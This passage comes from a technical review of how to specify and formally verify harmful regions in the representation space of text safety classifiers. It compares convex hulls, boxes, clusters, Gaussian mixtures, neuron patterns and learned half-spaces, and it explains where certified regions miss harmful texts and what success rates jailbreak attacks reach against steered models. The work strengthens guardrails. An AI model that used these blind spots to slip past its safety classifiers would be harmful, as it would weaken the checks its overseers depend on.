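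The trend towards later layers is clear in the small instruction-tuned model, borderline in the larger one (p = 0.053) and absent in the base model. Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves information about safety into the later layers. That is plausible, but they compared only one model with and without such tuning. The tuned version's score also fell by 4 points between layers 20 and 24 and rose by 5 by layer 28, so some of the variation may be noise.

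No later layer of the base model did better than layer 4, and this result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Early layers tend to reflect the wording of the input. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined which features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to harmful requests. Features at layer 3 mostly reflected words and short phrases, those at layer 7 concrete harmful scenarios, those at layer 11 intent and deception, and those at layer 15 broader policy violations. If layer 4 is enough for BeaverTails, wording may be enough too. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced their probes with a simple statistical classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. It scored between 84% and 100% on data from familiar sources, not far below the probes.

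It is better to compare layers on a held-out source, because high accuracy on familiar data is a poor reason to choose one. A region at an early layer would probably miss the ballot comment, which has no telltale word.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, describe a procedure that takes little compute and that a developer could adapt to choose a layer. At each layer, they used 500 training examples to find the direction along which the safe and unsafe averages are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They then computed the AUC along that direction on 100 validation examples and kept the layer with the highest value. On every benchmark where they compared the chosen layer with all the others, its AUC was within 0.015 of the best. Their validation examples came from the same datasets as the training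 examples, so a developer would have to replace them with examples from other datasets.

### A separate sentence encoder

Casadio and colleagues used a ready-made sentence encoder, trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, to produce the representations. A separate small network classifies them, so the verifier only has to analyse that network.

A separate encoder also makes certificates comparable. Kezins and colleagues had to define a different region for each of their three classifiers, because Llama's head can't meaningfully classify a vector from BERT. If three heads take their input from the same frozen encoder, one region can specify the harmful behaviour for all of them, and retraining a head doesn't change the region.

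Text-embedding models seem only slightly less accurate than general-purpose language models. With the same kind of linear probe, Ermellino and colleagues obtained F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.73 on ToxiGen from three text-embedding models and 0.74 to 0.75 from four general-purpose language models. Toxicity was the hardest task for both kinds of model, while the same methods scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on finance policies. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that implicit toxicity doesn't fit a single direction well. The lower toxicity scores may also come partly from the labels, since people often disagreed when ToxiGen labelled a text toxic.

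Combining several layers can help more than changing the encoder. Jiao and colleagues joined selected coordinates from every layer of a model and gained about 8 points over single-layer probes, although they also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which may account for some of the gain. This approach makes verification harder because the classifier's last step is no longer one weighted sum, and because a region over the joined coordinates can include combinations of values from different layers that no text would produce.

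### Whether a harm should form a convex region

The simplest regions to draw and verify are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A convex region can fit harmful behaviour badly. Suppose an encoder places threats near (4, 0), slurs near (0, 4), and news reports about both near (2, 2). Any convex region that contains the threats and the slurs also contains the point halfway between them, so it includes the news reports.

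The case for convexity comes from cognitive science, where Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people's natural concepts are convex regions in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) gives his two main grounds as experiments on how people divide up colours and the ease of learning convex regions. Convexity also follows if people sort things by the nearest typical example. The points closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. The points closer to it than to all the others are the overlap of several such sides, which is convex because each side is convex.

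Joining convex regions with "or" can produce a region that is not convex. Something is "red and round" if it lies in both regions, and their overlap is still convex, but "red or round" covers both regions and can leave a gap between them. Lists of harms consist largely of such alternatives. One BeaverTails category covers drug abuse, weapons and banned substances, and ToxiGen covers hatred of 13 groups. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) explains that Gärdenfors proposed single convex regions only for simple properties within one domain, such as colour, and treated a concept as a weighted set of such regions. His proposal gives more support to a separate region for each narrow kind of harm than to a single region for "toxic".

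It also concerns human judgements of similarity, and a network's vectors might be arranged quite differently. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured this in networks for images, audio, text, body movement and pictures of blood cells. The text network was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They used two measures:

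- For straight-line convexity, they took pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their vectors at a given layer. They ran these points through the remaining layers and counted how many still ended up in that class.
- For graph convexity, they linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. They counted how many of the stops along the way belonged to that class. This measure allows the class to follow a curve.

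Both scores were well above those for random labels in every domain, and they generally rose after fine-tuning. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be recognised better afterwards. The correlations were only 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the straight-line one, though Tětková and colleagues call the association strong.

These results are encouraging for regions in general but are weaker evidence about regions of harm. None of the classes was a kind of harm, and an average score can be high even when some lines pass through another class. More importantly, Tětková and colleagues defined each class by the network's own predictions, not by human labels. At the last layer, such classes are always convex because the head is linear. If a linear head gives two vectors logits of 1.5 and 0.5, it gives the point halfway between them a logit of 1.0. Every point on the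 line between two flagged texts is therefore flagged too, even if the classifier is wrong about both texts.

Later work also builds on convex regions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies Gärdenfors's idea to the vision model DINO. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a concept as an intersection of half-spaces, but notes that the boundaries of real concepts may be noisy and overlap.

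### When the encoder misplaces a text

A region defined in the classifier's own space has a more basic problem than its shape, because the same vector determines both whether a text falls inside the region and what score it gets. If the encoder places an unfamiliar harmful text among harmless ones, the head will probably miss it and the region will probably exclude it.

In the earlier example of the two comments about the town, the head had weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, and the first comment had the vector (1.2, 0.4). Suppose the other construction examples have similar vectors, so that the region is a box with the first coordinate between 1.0 and 1.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. The lowest logit in the box is 2 × 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is above zero, so the verifier returns UNSAT. The ballot comment, at (0.3, 0.9), is outside the box and has a logit of −0.8, so the classifier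 lets it through even though the certificate is valid.

If somebody had included the ballot comment among the construction examples, the box would have expanded to include it, the lowest logit would have been −0.8 and the verifier would have returned SAT. The method can therefore expose a misplaced text only if someone has already collected it. Kezins and colleagues found several such texts, since some of their construction examples scored far below the threshold.

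Fine-tuning can make it harder to notice that the region leaves out a kind of harm. It pulls together the texts that the classifier learns to treat as harmful, which makes their region more compact and easier to certify. But texts with a kind of harm that the training data lacked may stay among the harmless texts, however compact the region is.

It is hard to say how often encoders misplace harmful texts. Wang and colleagues' probes also read the last layer at the last token, but their failures on unfamiliar sources may have come from the probes themselves rather than the encoder, as David and Fomin's better results with Llama-3.1-8B suggest.

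A developer can tell these cases apart by training a new probe on the vectors of some missed texts and of harmless texts in the same style. If the probe separates new examples of the two, the vectors contain the difference and the developer can redraw the region to use it. If even a flexible probe trained on plenty of examples fails, redrawing the region is unlikely to work, and the developer needs a different layer or encoder.

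### A second model as a reference

An obvious remedy is to let another model define the harm. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, did this for images with a specification language called Con_spec. They checked ResNet18, an image classifier, against concepts taken from CLIP, a model that its developers trained to match images with captions. Their procedure had four steps:

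1. For each concept, such as "metallic", they wrote captions like "a photo of a metallic object" and averaged CLIP's vectors for them. The result is a direction that stands for the concept.
2. They ran training images through both models and fitted a map from ResNet18's vectors to CLIP's. The map has the form Mz + d, where z is the ResNet18 vector, M a matrix and d a fixed shift.
3. They measured how strongly an image shows a concept by the angle between its mapped vector and the concept's direction.
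4. They wrote rules such as "if the classifier predicts truck, wheels must be stronger than ears", and had a solver look for violations within a chosen region of ResNet18's space.

The map is linear apart from the shift, and ResNet18's head is also linear, so the solver took at most a few seconds per rule. Finding the directions did not require images labelled with concepts. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's version of each concept.

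The same construction would work for text. One could draw a harmful region in a sentence encoder's space, fit a map from the guardrail's space to the encoder's, and require the head to flag every vector that the map sends into the region. The definition of harm would then not depend on how training arranged the examples in the guardrail's space.

It would not solve the circularity problem, however, because the map starts from the guardrail's own vector. If the guardrail's encoder gives a harmful and a harmless text the same vector, the map must give both the same output. In one of Mangal and colleagues' examples, ResNet18 misclassified an image of a plane as a ship. CLIP, which supplied the new concepts, classified the plane correctly when it received the image itself, but it also classified the plane as a ship when it received ResNet18's vector through the map.

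The map adds errors of its own. On test images it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, so a proof about mapped vectors may not hold for the vectors CLIP would have produced. The reference model's representations can also fail to separate harmful text from harmless text. A sentence encoder may place an insult close to a comment that quotes the insult to object to it, because the two share a topic and most of their words.

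The reference model must take the text itself as input to avoid depending on the guardrail's encoder at all. No map is then needed, but a proof about the guardrail would have to connect two spaces through both complete encoders, which is beyond current methods. Developers can still use the reference model for testing. They can run a large collection of unlabelled texts through both models and have people read those that the guardrail passes but that fall inside the reference model's harmful region. This could find the ballot comment, which developers could then add to the construction examples.

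How much such a search finds depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Jiao and colleagues combined detectors built on four language models and found at best a modest gain. The best combination scored 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single detector. Combining the detectors for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 85.2%, lower than either alone. These scores are averages on benchmarks whose training data all the detectors had seen, so they don't show how much a second encoder would help with unfamiliar kinds of harm.

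## Enclosing the examples in boxes, clusters and Gaussian mixtures

After a model turns the construction examples into vectors, someone has to decide which points around and between them also count as harmful. The examples alone don't determine the answer, because infinitely many shapes contain those vectors and each covers a different set of unseen texts.

To compare the shapes, suppose a model represents three toxic comments as the points A (1, 0.2), B (0.2, 1) and C (0.8, 0.8).

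### The convex hull

The tightest convex shape around a set of points is their convex hull, which consists of every weighted average of the points:

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

For A, B and C, the hull is the triangle with the three comments at its corners, and its area is 0.16. In higher dimensions the hull has flat faces instead of edges, and the number of faces can grow very quickly. Casadio and colleagues say that building a hull around p points in m dimensions takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps. For 10,000 examples, that is about 10⁶⁰ steps in the 30 dimensions of their experiments and about 10⁸¹⁹² in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Faster methods build a smaller shape inside the hull, but Casadio and colleagues say that such shapes contain almost no sentences.

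A developer with a linear head would not need to list the hull's faces. A linear-programming solver can test whether a new text lies inside the hull by searching for a weighted average of the examples' vectors that equals the text's vector. The lowest logit in the hull is the lowest among the examples, because a linear head never gives an average of several vectors a lower logit than the lowest of theirs. A verifier would therefore return UNSAT exactly when the classifier flags every construction example, so a proof over the hull can't uncover a failure that running the classifier on the examples would miss.

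The hull may also be too tight. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for verifying text classifiers, uses a two-dimensional drawing to argue that a hull around several sentences has a good chance of containing unseen ones. That is less likely in hundreds of dimensions. A text lies inside the hull only if it stays within the examples' range in every direction, including diagonal ones, and a new text can easily fall outside that range in at least one direction.

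### A single box

A box only limits each coordinate separately. For each coordinate j, one records the lowest value lⱼ and the highest value uⱼ among the examples. The box contains every vector x for which

lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j.

This takes one pass through the data. For A, B and C, the box runs from 0.2 to 1 on both axes. Its area is 0.64, four times that of the triangle.

Much of the extra area lies around the corner at (0.2, 0.2). This point has B's first coordinate and A's second, but none of the three comments is low on both. It is 0.8 away from the nearest example, while C is 0.63 away from both A and B. The specification requires the classifier to flag this point, which is a mistake if the encoder places harmless comments there. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions, because the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion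 corners, so 10,000 examples leave nearly all of them empty.

Each side of the box also depends on the most extreme example in that direction. A single mislabelled record can stretch the box, and adding correct examples never shrinks it. This matters for ToxiGen, because human raters rejected many of its toxic labels.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, compared boxes with balls and "octagons" in a system that warns when an image classifier receives an unfamiliar kind of image. They found balls too coarse, because a ball must be equally wide in every direction. An octagon can fit more closely than a box because it also limits the sum and difference of each pair of coordinates. In the example, the coordinates of A, B and C add up to at least 1.2, so an octagon would exclude the box's corner at (0.2, 0.2), where they add up to 0.4. But an octagon for Llama-3.1-8B,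 which has 4,096 coordinates, would need these limits for about 8.4 million pairs.

On images of handwritten digits, boxes at four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons at one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The boxes had an advantage in this comparison because they used information from three more layers.

Casadio and colleagues also consider zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c plus several fixed vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. It can fit better than a box and is still cheap to build, but most verifiers don't accept it. That objection has no force for a linear head with weights w and bias b, because the lowest logit in a zonotope is simply w·c + b − |w·g₁| − |w·g₂| − …

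### Rotating the box

A box with sides parallel to the axes fits badly when the examples lie along a diagonal, as A and B do. Both Casadio and colleagues and Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the axes with a singular value decomposition:

1. Stack the example vectors as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Factor it as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, in order of how far the examples extend along them.
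3. Replace each example x by x̃ = Vᵀx, which gives its coordinates along those directions.
4. Draw the box around the new coordinates.

For A, B and C, the new axes run along the two diagonals, so the new coordinates are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The box runs from 0.85 to 1.13 on the first and from −0.57 to 0.57 on the second. Its area is 0.32, half that of the unrotated box. The point (0.2, 0.2) has a first coordinate of 0.28, so it now lies outside the box. However, the rotated box has empty corners at (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.2), which were outside the unrotated box.

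The head expects the original coordinates, so its weights need the same rotation: w̃ = Vᵀw. Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VVᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The weighted sum is therefore unchanged:

w̃ᵀx̃ = (Vᵀw)ᵀ(Vᵀx) = wᵀVVᵀx = wᵀx.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1. At A, the weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. After the rotation, the weights are 0.707 and 2.121, A's coordinates are 0.849 and 0.566, and the sum is still 1.8. The bias doesn't change either, so a proof about a box in the rotated coordinates is an exact proof about a tilted box in the original space.

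The rotation often reduces the volume of the box but is not guaranteed to minimise it, although Kezins and colleagues write that it does. For example, if most examples sit at two opposite corners of a rectangle 2 units long and 1 unit wide, and a few sit at the other two corners, the direction of greatest spread runs almost along the diagonal joining the first two. A box aligned with that direction has nearly twice the area of the rectangle.

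Casadio and colleagues also reduced the 384 coordinates that their sentence encoder produces to 30, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They trained their classifier on these 30 coordinates, so a box over them bounds all of the classifier's inputs. The heads that Kezins and colleagues built take every coordinate of the representation as input, so leaving some coordinates out of the box would have left those inputs unbounded.

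### Shrinking the box to exclude harmless examples

A box around the harmful examples may contain known harmless ones. Casadio and colleagues remove these one at a time:

1. For each coordinate, find which of the two sides is closer to the harmless example.
2. Count how many harmful examples the box would lose if that side moved inwards to just past the harmless one.
3. Move only the side that loses the fewest.

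Suppose a harmless comment lies at (0.3, 0.3), inside the unrotated box around A, B and C. Moving the left side just past 0.3 to exclude the comment also excludes B, and moving the bottom side just past 0.3 also excludes A. Every side of the tightest box touches an example, so moving any side inward excludes at least one known harmful text. Rotating the box would exclude the harmless comment while keeping A, B and C inside.

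A cut also excludes very little besides the harmless example. If the left side moves to exclude the harmless comment, a rewording of it at (0.31, 0.3) is still inside the box. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that correctly labels such a rewording as harmless can never be verified on that box.

Shrinking also requires a good collection of harmless texts, because it can only remove texts in that collection. Kezins and colleagues drew their boxes from harmful examples alone and did not shrink them.

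### Several boxes from clusters

One can instead divide the examples into clusters and draw a box around each. The union of the boxes need not be convex, so it can exclude harmless texts that lie between different kinds of harm.

Casadio and colleagues clustered the examples with k-means, in which the developer chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm assigns each example to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

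With two clusters, k-means might put A and C in one cluster and B in the other. The box for A and C runs from 0.8 to 1 on the first axis and from 0.2 to 0.8 on the second. The box for B is the single point (0.2, 1). The total area falls to 0.12, and neither box contains the empty corner at (0.2, 0.2).

The grouping is arbitrary, however, because C is exactly as far from A as from B. If the algorithm had put C with B, their box would have run from 0.2 to 0.8 on the first axis and from 0.8 to 1 on the second, and A would have been alone. An unseen comment at (0.9, 0.5) counts as harmful only under the first grouping, and one at (0.5, 0.9) only under the second. Real data rarely contain exact ties, but many examples lie about halfway between two clusters.

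Henzinger and colleagues found that clustering could make their boxes substantially more precise. They kept adding clusters until the improvement in fit fell below a set threshold. Casadio and colleagues tried 50 to 250 clusters and also shrank the boxes, because clustering alone doesn't guarantee that harmless examples fall outside them.

Kezins and colleagues did not want to fix the number of clusters in advance. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points:

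1. For each example, measure the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. This core distance is large where examples are sparse.
2. Redefine the distance between two examples as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. Isolated examples thus move further away from everything else.
3. Link all the examples into a tree with the smallest possible total distance.
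4. Cut the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree falls apart into groups. Keep the groups that hold together over a wide range of distances and have at least a minimum number of members.

HDBSCAN leaves the remaining examples unclustered and labels them noise. Setting the minimum cluster size too low produces false sub-clusters, according to scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*. Kezins and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B.

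They also set m to the same number, so a higher minimum size also raised the density requirement. In an example from the documentation of the software library hdbscan, setting both values to 60 made the algorithm find only two clusters in a collection of handwritten digits and label most points noise. Lowering m to 15 while keeping the minimum size at 60 recovered several of the lost clusters.

Kezins and colleagues drew a box for each cluster, so the noise examples have no box of their own. Unless they happen to fall inside a cluster's box, the specification no longer requires the classifier to flag them, even though they are in the collection that is supposed to define harm. In the example, if HDBSCAN put A with C, it would label B noise because it does not form one-point clusters, whereas k-means would keep B as a one-point cluster.

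Discarding examples as noise matters because the discarded examples are not a random selection. If the encoder places a toxic comment far from the others, as it might place the ballot comment, that comment is more likely both to be labelled noise and to be missed by the classifier. Kezins and colleagues do not report how many of their 10,000 examples were labelled noise, so readers can't tell how much of the collection the cluster boxes represent.

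Cosine distance creates another difficulty because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. Kezins and colleagues chose it because they consider direction a better guide to meaning than length. But a box's bounds depend on length too, as does the head's logit. The vector (0.4, 0.4) has a cosine distance of zero from C, although it is half as long. A box around both has to run from 0.4 to 0.8 on each axis, so a cluster of vectors with similar directions can still need a large box.

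Rotation has the opposite effect on small clusters. Kezins and colleagues rotate the axes separately for each cluster, and a minimum cluster size of 25 allows clusters of only 25 examples. Twenty-five points span at most 25 directions, so in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the rotated box around them has zero width in at least 4,071 directions. The box covers little beyond its own examples, because a new text would have to match the cluster exactly in every one of those directions, which practically never happens. Casadio and colleagues avoided the problem by rotating the whole dataset once, before drawing any boxes.

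Widening the boxes can help when examples are scarce. Henzinger and colleagues extended each box by 10% for a dataset of traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. A percentage increase leaves a side of zero width unchanged, so a flat box would need a fixed margin, and someone would have to justify the size of that margin.

Henzinger and colleagues also built their boxes only from images the network had classified correctly. This is reasonable for a warning system but unsuitable for a specification of harm, because it removes every known failure before verification starts. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) keeps both correctly classified and misclassified examples, and gives the misclassified ones separate boxes. Kezins and colleagues did not filter their examples by the classifier's output.

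### A Gaussian mixture

A box treats all the points inside it alike, whether they lie in a crowd of examples or in an empty corner. A Gaussian mixture instead gives every point a density, which is high where the examples are concentrated and falls off gradually. Kezins and colleagues fitted a mixture of K components:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

The weights π add up to 1. Each component N is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its width and tilt. In d dimensions its density is

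N(x; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where the π in the first factor is the ordinary number 3.14… and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The usual fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates how far each component accounts for each example, and then recalculates the weights, centres and covariances from those estimates.

A Gaussian component with a full covariance matrix can tilt in any direction, because the matrix includes the covariance between every pair of coordinates. If the matrix is diagonal, it includes only the variance of each coordinate, so the component stays aligned with the coordinate axes.

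Three points are far too few for a real fit, but they illustrate the difference between a full and a diagonal covariance. A single Gaussian fitted to A, B and C has its centre at (0.67, 0.67). A full covariance captures the tendency of one coordinate to be low when the other is high, so the density at the empty corner (0.2, 0.2) is about 77,000 times lower than at A. A diagonal covariance ignores this relationship, and the density at the corner is 63% of that at A. A diagonal Gaussian therefore has much the same weakness as an unrotated box.

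Full covariance matrices need a lot of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, each one has about 8.4 million separate entries, compared with 4,096 for a diagonal matrix. If a component has no more examples than there are dimensions, the examples don't vary in at least one direction. The variance in that direction is zero, so Σ has no inverse and the density can't be computed. Adding a small constant to the variances prevents this, but the constant, rather than the data, then determines the component's width in those directions.

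The number of examples has to be far larger than the number of dimensions. If it is only slightly larger, the examples will lie close together by chance in some directions. The fitted Gaussian will be too narrow in those directions and will give unseen harmful texts a very low density.

Kezins and colleagues measured how well their regions fit using 9,900 examples, only 2.4 times the number of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components of equal size would have 3,300 examples each, fewer than the number of dimensions. They therefore tried a full covariance for Llama only with a single component, and eventually chose three components with diagonal covariances. They chose three components with full covariances for GPT-2 and one component with a full covariance for BERT.

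A mixture gives every point in the space some density, so it needs a cut-off before it can serve as a region. Kezins and colleagues count a text as inside if its density is above the fifth percentile. The natural reading is that one computes the density at every construction example, sorts the results and takes the value t that 5% of the examples fall below. The region is then

R = {x : p(x) > t}.

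For 9,900 examples, this deliberately leaves about 495 known harmful texts outside the region. These are the unusual ones, like the texts HDBSCAN labels as noise. The region is a convex ellipsoid (a stretched ball) if the mixture has one component, but it can have separate parts if there are several.

The region also fits the examples less closely than it would in two dimensions. Nearly all random draws from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions lie between 62 and 66 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of coordinates add up. The density is still highest at the centre, so the region includes the whole interior, where there are practically no draws. A harmless text with average values in most coordinates would fall inside it.

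Kezins and colleagues use the cut-off only to test how well the mixture fits. When they calculate the probability that a classifier flags harmful text, they use the entire mixture, including the low-density parts outside R, so the certificate they report is not specific to the region they used to test the fit.

### From one sentence to a whole category

Kezins and colleagues adapted their boxes from ANTONIO, a tool that mainly drew each box around a single sentence and its variants. Its test case was a dataset of questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to recognise and answer truthfully. For Casadio and colleagues' example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the tool makes six variants, for instance by deleting a word or changing the tense, and draws one box around the seven sentences. Repeating this for every such question in the dataset gives 3,400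 small boxes.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that still uses this kind of box. It has 1,080 boxes in 30 dimensions, each around one sentence and its variants, and verifiers have 20 seconds for each box.

ANTONIO could also draw a box around a whole category, but Casadio and colleagues reported that verifiers failed to prove the classifications inside such boxes. In later experiments they included the category box as an extreme case, and it failed as they expected. On a dataset of medical questions, one verifier certified 4% of the boxes around 250 clusters, but 50% of the boxes that each enclosed a single sentence and its machine-written rewordings. On the robot questions, it certified at most 1.3% of the cluster boxes and 2.6% of the sentence boxes.

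The two kinds of box also rest on different assumptions. A box around one sentence and its variants assumes only that if the original asks whether the speaker is a robot, so do its near copies. People can check this by reading the variants, and it is sometimes false. Casadio and colleagues left negation out for the medical questions because it could change the correct label. Extending the assumption to the points between the variants is still an extrapolation, but a short one.

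The examples in a category box share only a label. The ToxiGen box contains insults about women, insults about Chinese people and every combination of coordinate values in between. Nobody has shown that a text with the first coordinate of one insult and the second coordinate of another would be toxic. The requirement has changed from treating rewordings of a sentence alike to flagging everything within the range of the examples. A category box could cover the ballot comment, which a set of near copies could not, but only by also covering a lot of space where there is no evidence that texts are toxic.

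Before ANTONIO existed, Henzinger and colleagues drew boxes around whole categories. If an image fell outside the boxes for its predicted class, their system warned that the prediction might be wrong. They stated that a point inside a box need not belong to the class. A corner of the box with no examples in it could, at worst, cause a missed warning. Kezins and colleagues instead treat every point inside the box as harmful, so their classifier has to raise an alarm even in the empty corners.

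## Other ways to define the region: neuron patterns, half-spaces, cones and learned barriers

A box around harmful examples ends at the most extreme example in each direction, but harmful behaviour may not end there. Other methods set the boundary using the network's neurons or using harmless examples that lie outside the harmful region.

### Patterns of active neurons

In many networks, a neuron's output is max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron is on if x is positive and off otherwise. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines a class by the neurons that are on for nearly all its examples and those that are off for nearly all of them.

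They proposed this because the usual specification for images, a small ball around each training image, covers so little. In the verification competition that supplied their networks, the largest radius was 0.05. Any two images of the same handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset were much further apart than that, and the balls around the training images contained none of the test images. Geng and colleagues find a pattern and check it as follows:

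1. Choose a share δ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Run all the training examples of the class through the network and count how often each neuron is on.
3. If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the examples, the pattern requires it to be on. If it is on for at most 1 − δ of them, the pattern requires it to be off. All other neurons are free.
4. Ask a verifier whether any input with this pattern gets a different label.

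Suppose that among 100 toxic comments, four neurons are on for 99, 60, 1 and 96 comments. With δ = 0.98, the first must be on, the third must be off, and the other two are free. With δ = 0.95, the fourth must be on as well. Lowering δ therefore adds requirements and makes the region smaller, as the results for the digit 1 show:

| δ | Test images of a 1 with the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits with the pattern |
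|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99 the pattern covers 84% of the test images, far fewer than 99%, because δ applies to each neuron separately and an image has to match hundreds of neurons. The verifier proved that the network classifies every image that matches this pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits. The 84% in their abstract is for the digit 1, which had the best coverage, and the other digits ranged from 71% to 82%.

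Many of the requirements turned out to be unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove the requirement on one neuron at a time and rerun the verifier, restoring the requirement if the proof fails. For the digit 0, this cut the number of neurons with a requirement from 751 to 480 and raised coverage of the test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. It took 751 verifier runs. A faster version that removes the requirements on random groups of neurons needed 33 runs and reached 93.0% coverage.

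Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering a whole class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of it. That would be misleading for harm, because their search enlarges the region only as long as the classifier gets everything in it right. If freeing a neuron would bring in the ballot comment, which the classifier misses, the proof would fail and the search would restore the requirement on that neuron, leaving the comment out of the harmful region. The method can show how far a network's consistent behaviour extends, but a specification must make it possible to detect the network's errors.

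It also requires a proof through every layer with neurons in the pattern. The 2024 paper calls this currently impossible for VGG-19, an image network from 2014, and the 2022 paper leaves transformers to future work.

### Planes between safe and harmful text

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define the safe region instead and treat everything outside it as harmful. Their method, Safety Polytope, builds on earlier work that took the convex hull of safe demonstrations. Since computing a hull is hopeless in thousands of dimensions, they train a set of flat boundaries. A text with features f is safe if

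φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where φₖ is the direction that boundary k faces and ξₖ is its threshold. A text that exceeds even one threshold is harmful.

With this approach, only the safe region has to be convex, which removes one difficulty with convex regions. In the earlier example, any convex region containing the threats near (4, 0) and the slurs near (0, 4) also contained the news reports near (2, 2). The rules x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 3 separate the news reports from the threats and slurs, because they satisfy both rules, while the threats break the first and the slurs break the second.

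The features come from an added layer that turns the model's vector into 16,384 numbers, most of which training pushes towards zero. Writing [a]₊ for max(0, a), the training loss is

Σ over safe texts Σₖ [κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ]₊ + Σ over harmful texts [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊ + penalties on large features and weights.

The first sum penalises a safe text unless it stays below every threshold by at least the margin κ. The second penalises a harmful text unless it exceeds the threshold of one boundary, z, by at least κ. The algorithm first assigns each harmful text to the boundary it violates most, then moves some texts to other boundaries they violate, to spread the texts across more boundaries.

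Chen and colleagues used the boundaries to steer three chat models. Whenever a vector left the safe region during generation, they looked for a small change that would bring it back. They trained the boundaries on 80% of the attack prompts from the three methods that worked best against each model, and tested them against nine methods. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

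Nearly all the remaining failures for Qwen came from one attack that adapts to its target and still succeeded every time. The other eight attacks had an average success rate of 0.8%. For Ministral, steering under attack often produced incoherent text, so part of the improvement may have come from nonsense that didn't count as harmful.

Good steering doesn't imply that the polytope's boundaries are in the right place. They classified between 84% and 91% of the test data correctly. An ordinary neural network of the same size was more accurate for every model, scoring between 88% and 97%, yet steering with it stopped fewer attacks. Classification accuracy matters more than steering for a specification, so the polytope had no advantage for that purpose.

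A region with learned boundaries may be easier to interpret, however. Chen and colleagues also trained boundaries on BeaverTails without using the dataset's harm category labels. Some boundaries still specialised, with one responding to mentions of kidnapping and another to bullying. A developer could use this specialisation to describe which kinds of harm a certificate covers.

The results again depend heavily on the choice of examples. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, trained Safety Polytope on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 others, whereas the original tests could include behaviours that also appeared in training. Attacks on Ministral-8B succeeded 23.9% of the time in their test, compared with the 3.3% that Chen and colleagues reported. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to the stricter split.

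### How many planes a harm needs

Uehara and colleagues trained a separate set of planes for each category in BeaverTails. When they started from random planes on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25 across categories. Many of the planes were redundant, and adding extra planes often left accuracy unchanged.

They then replaced the added layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a long list of feature values, mostly zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. They clustered the harmful examples by these features and started with one plane per cluster, facing the cluster's centre. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

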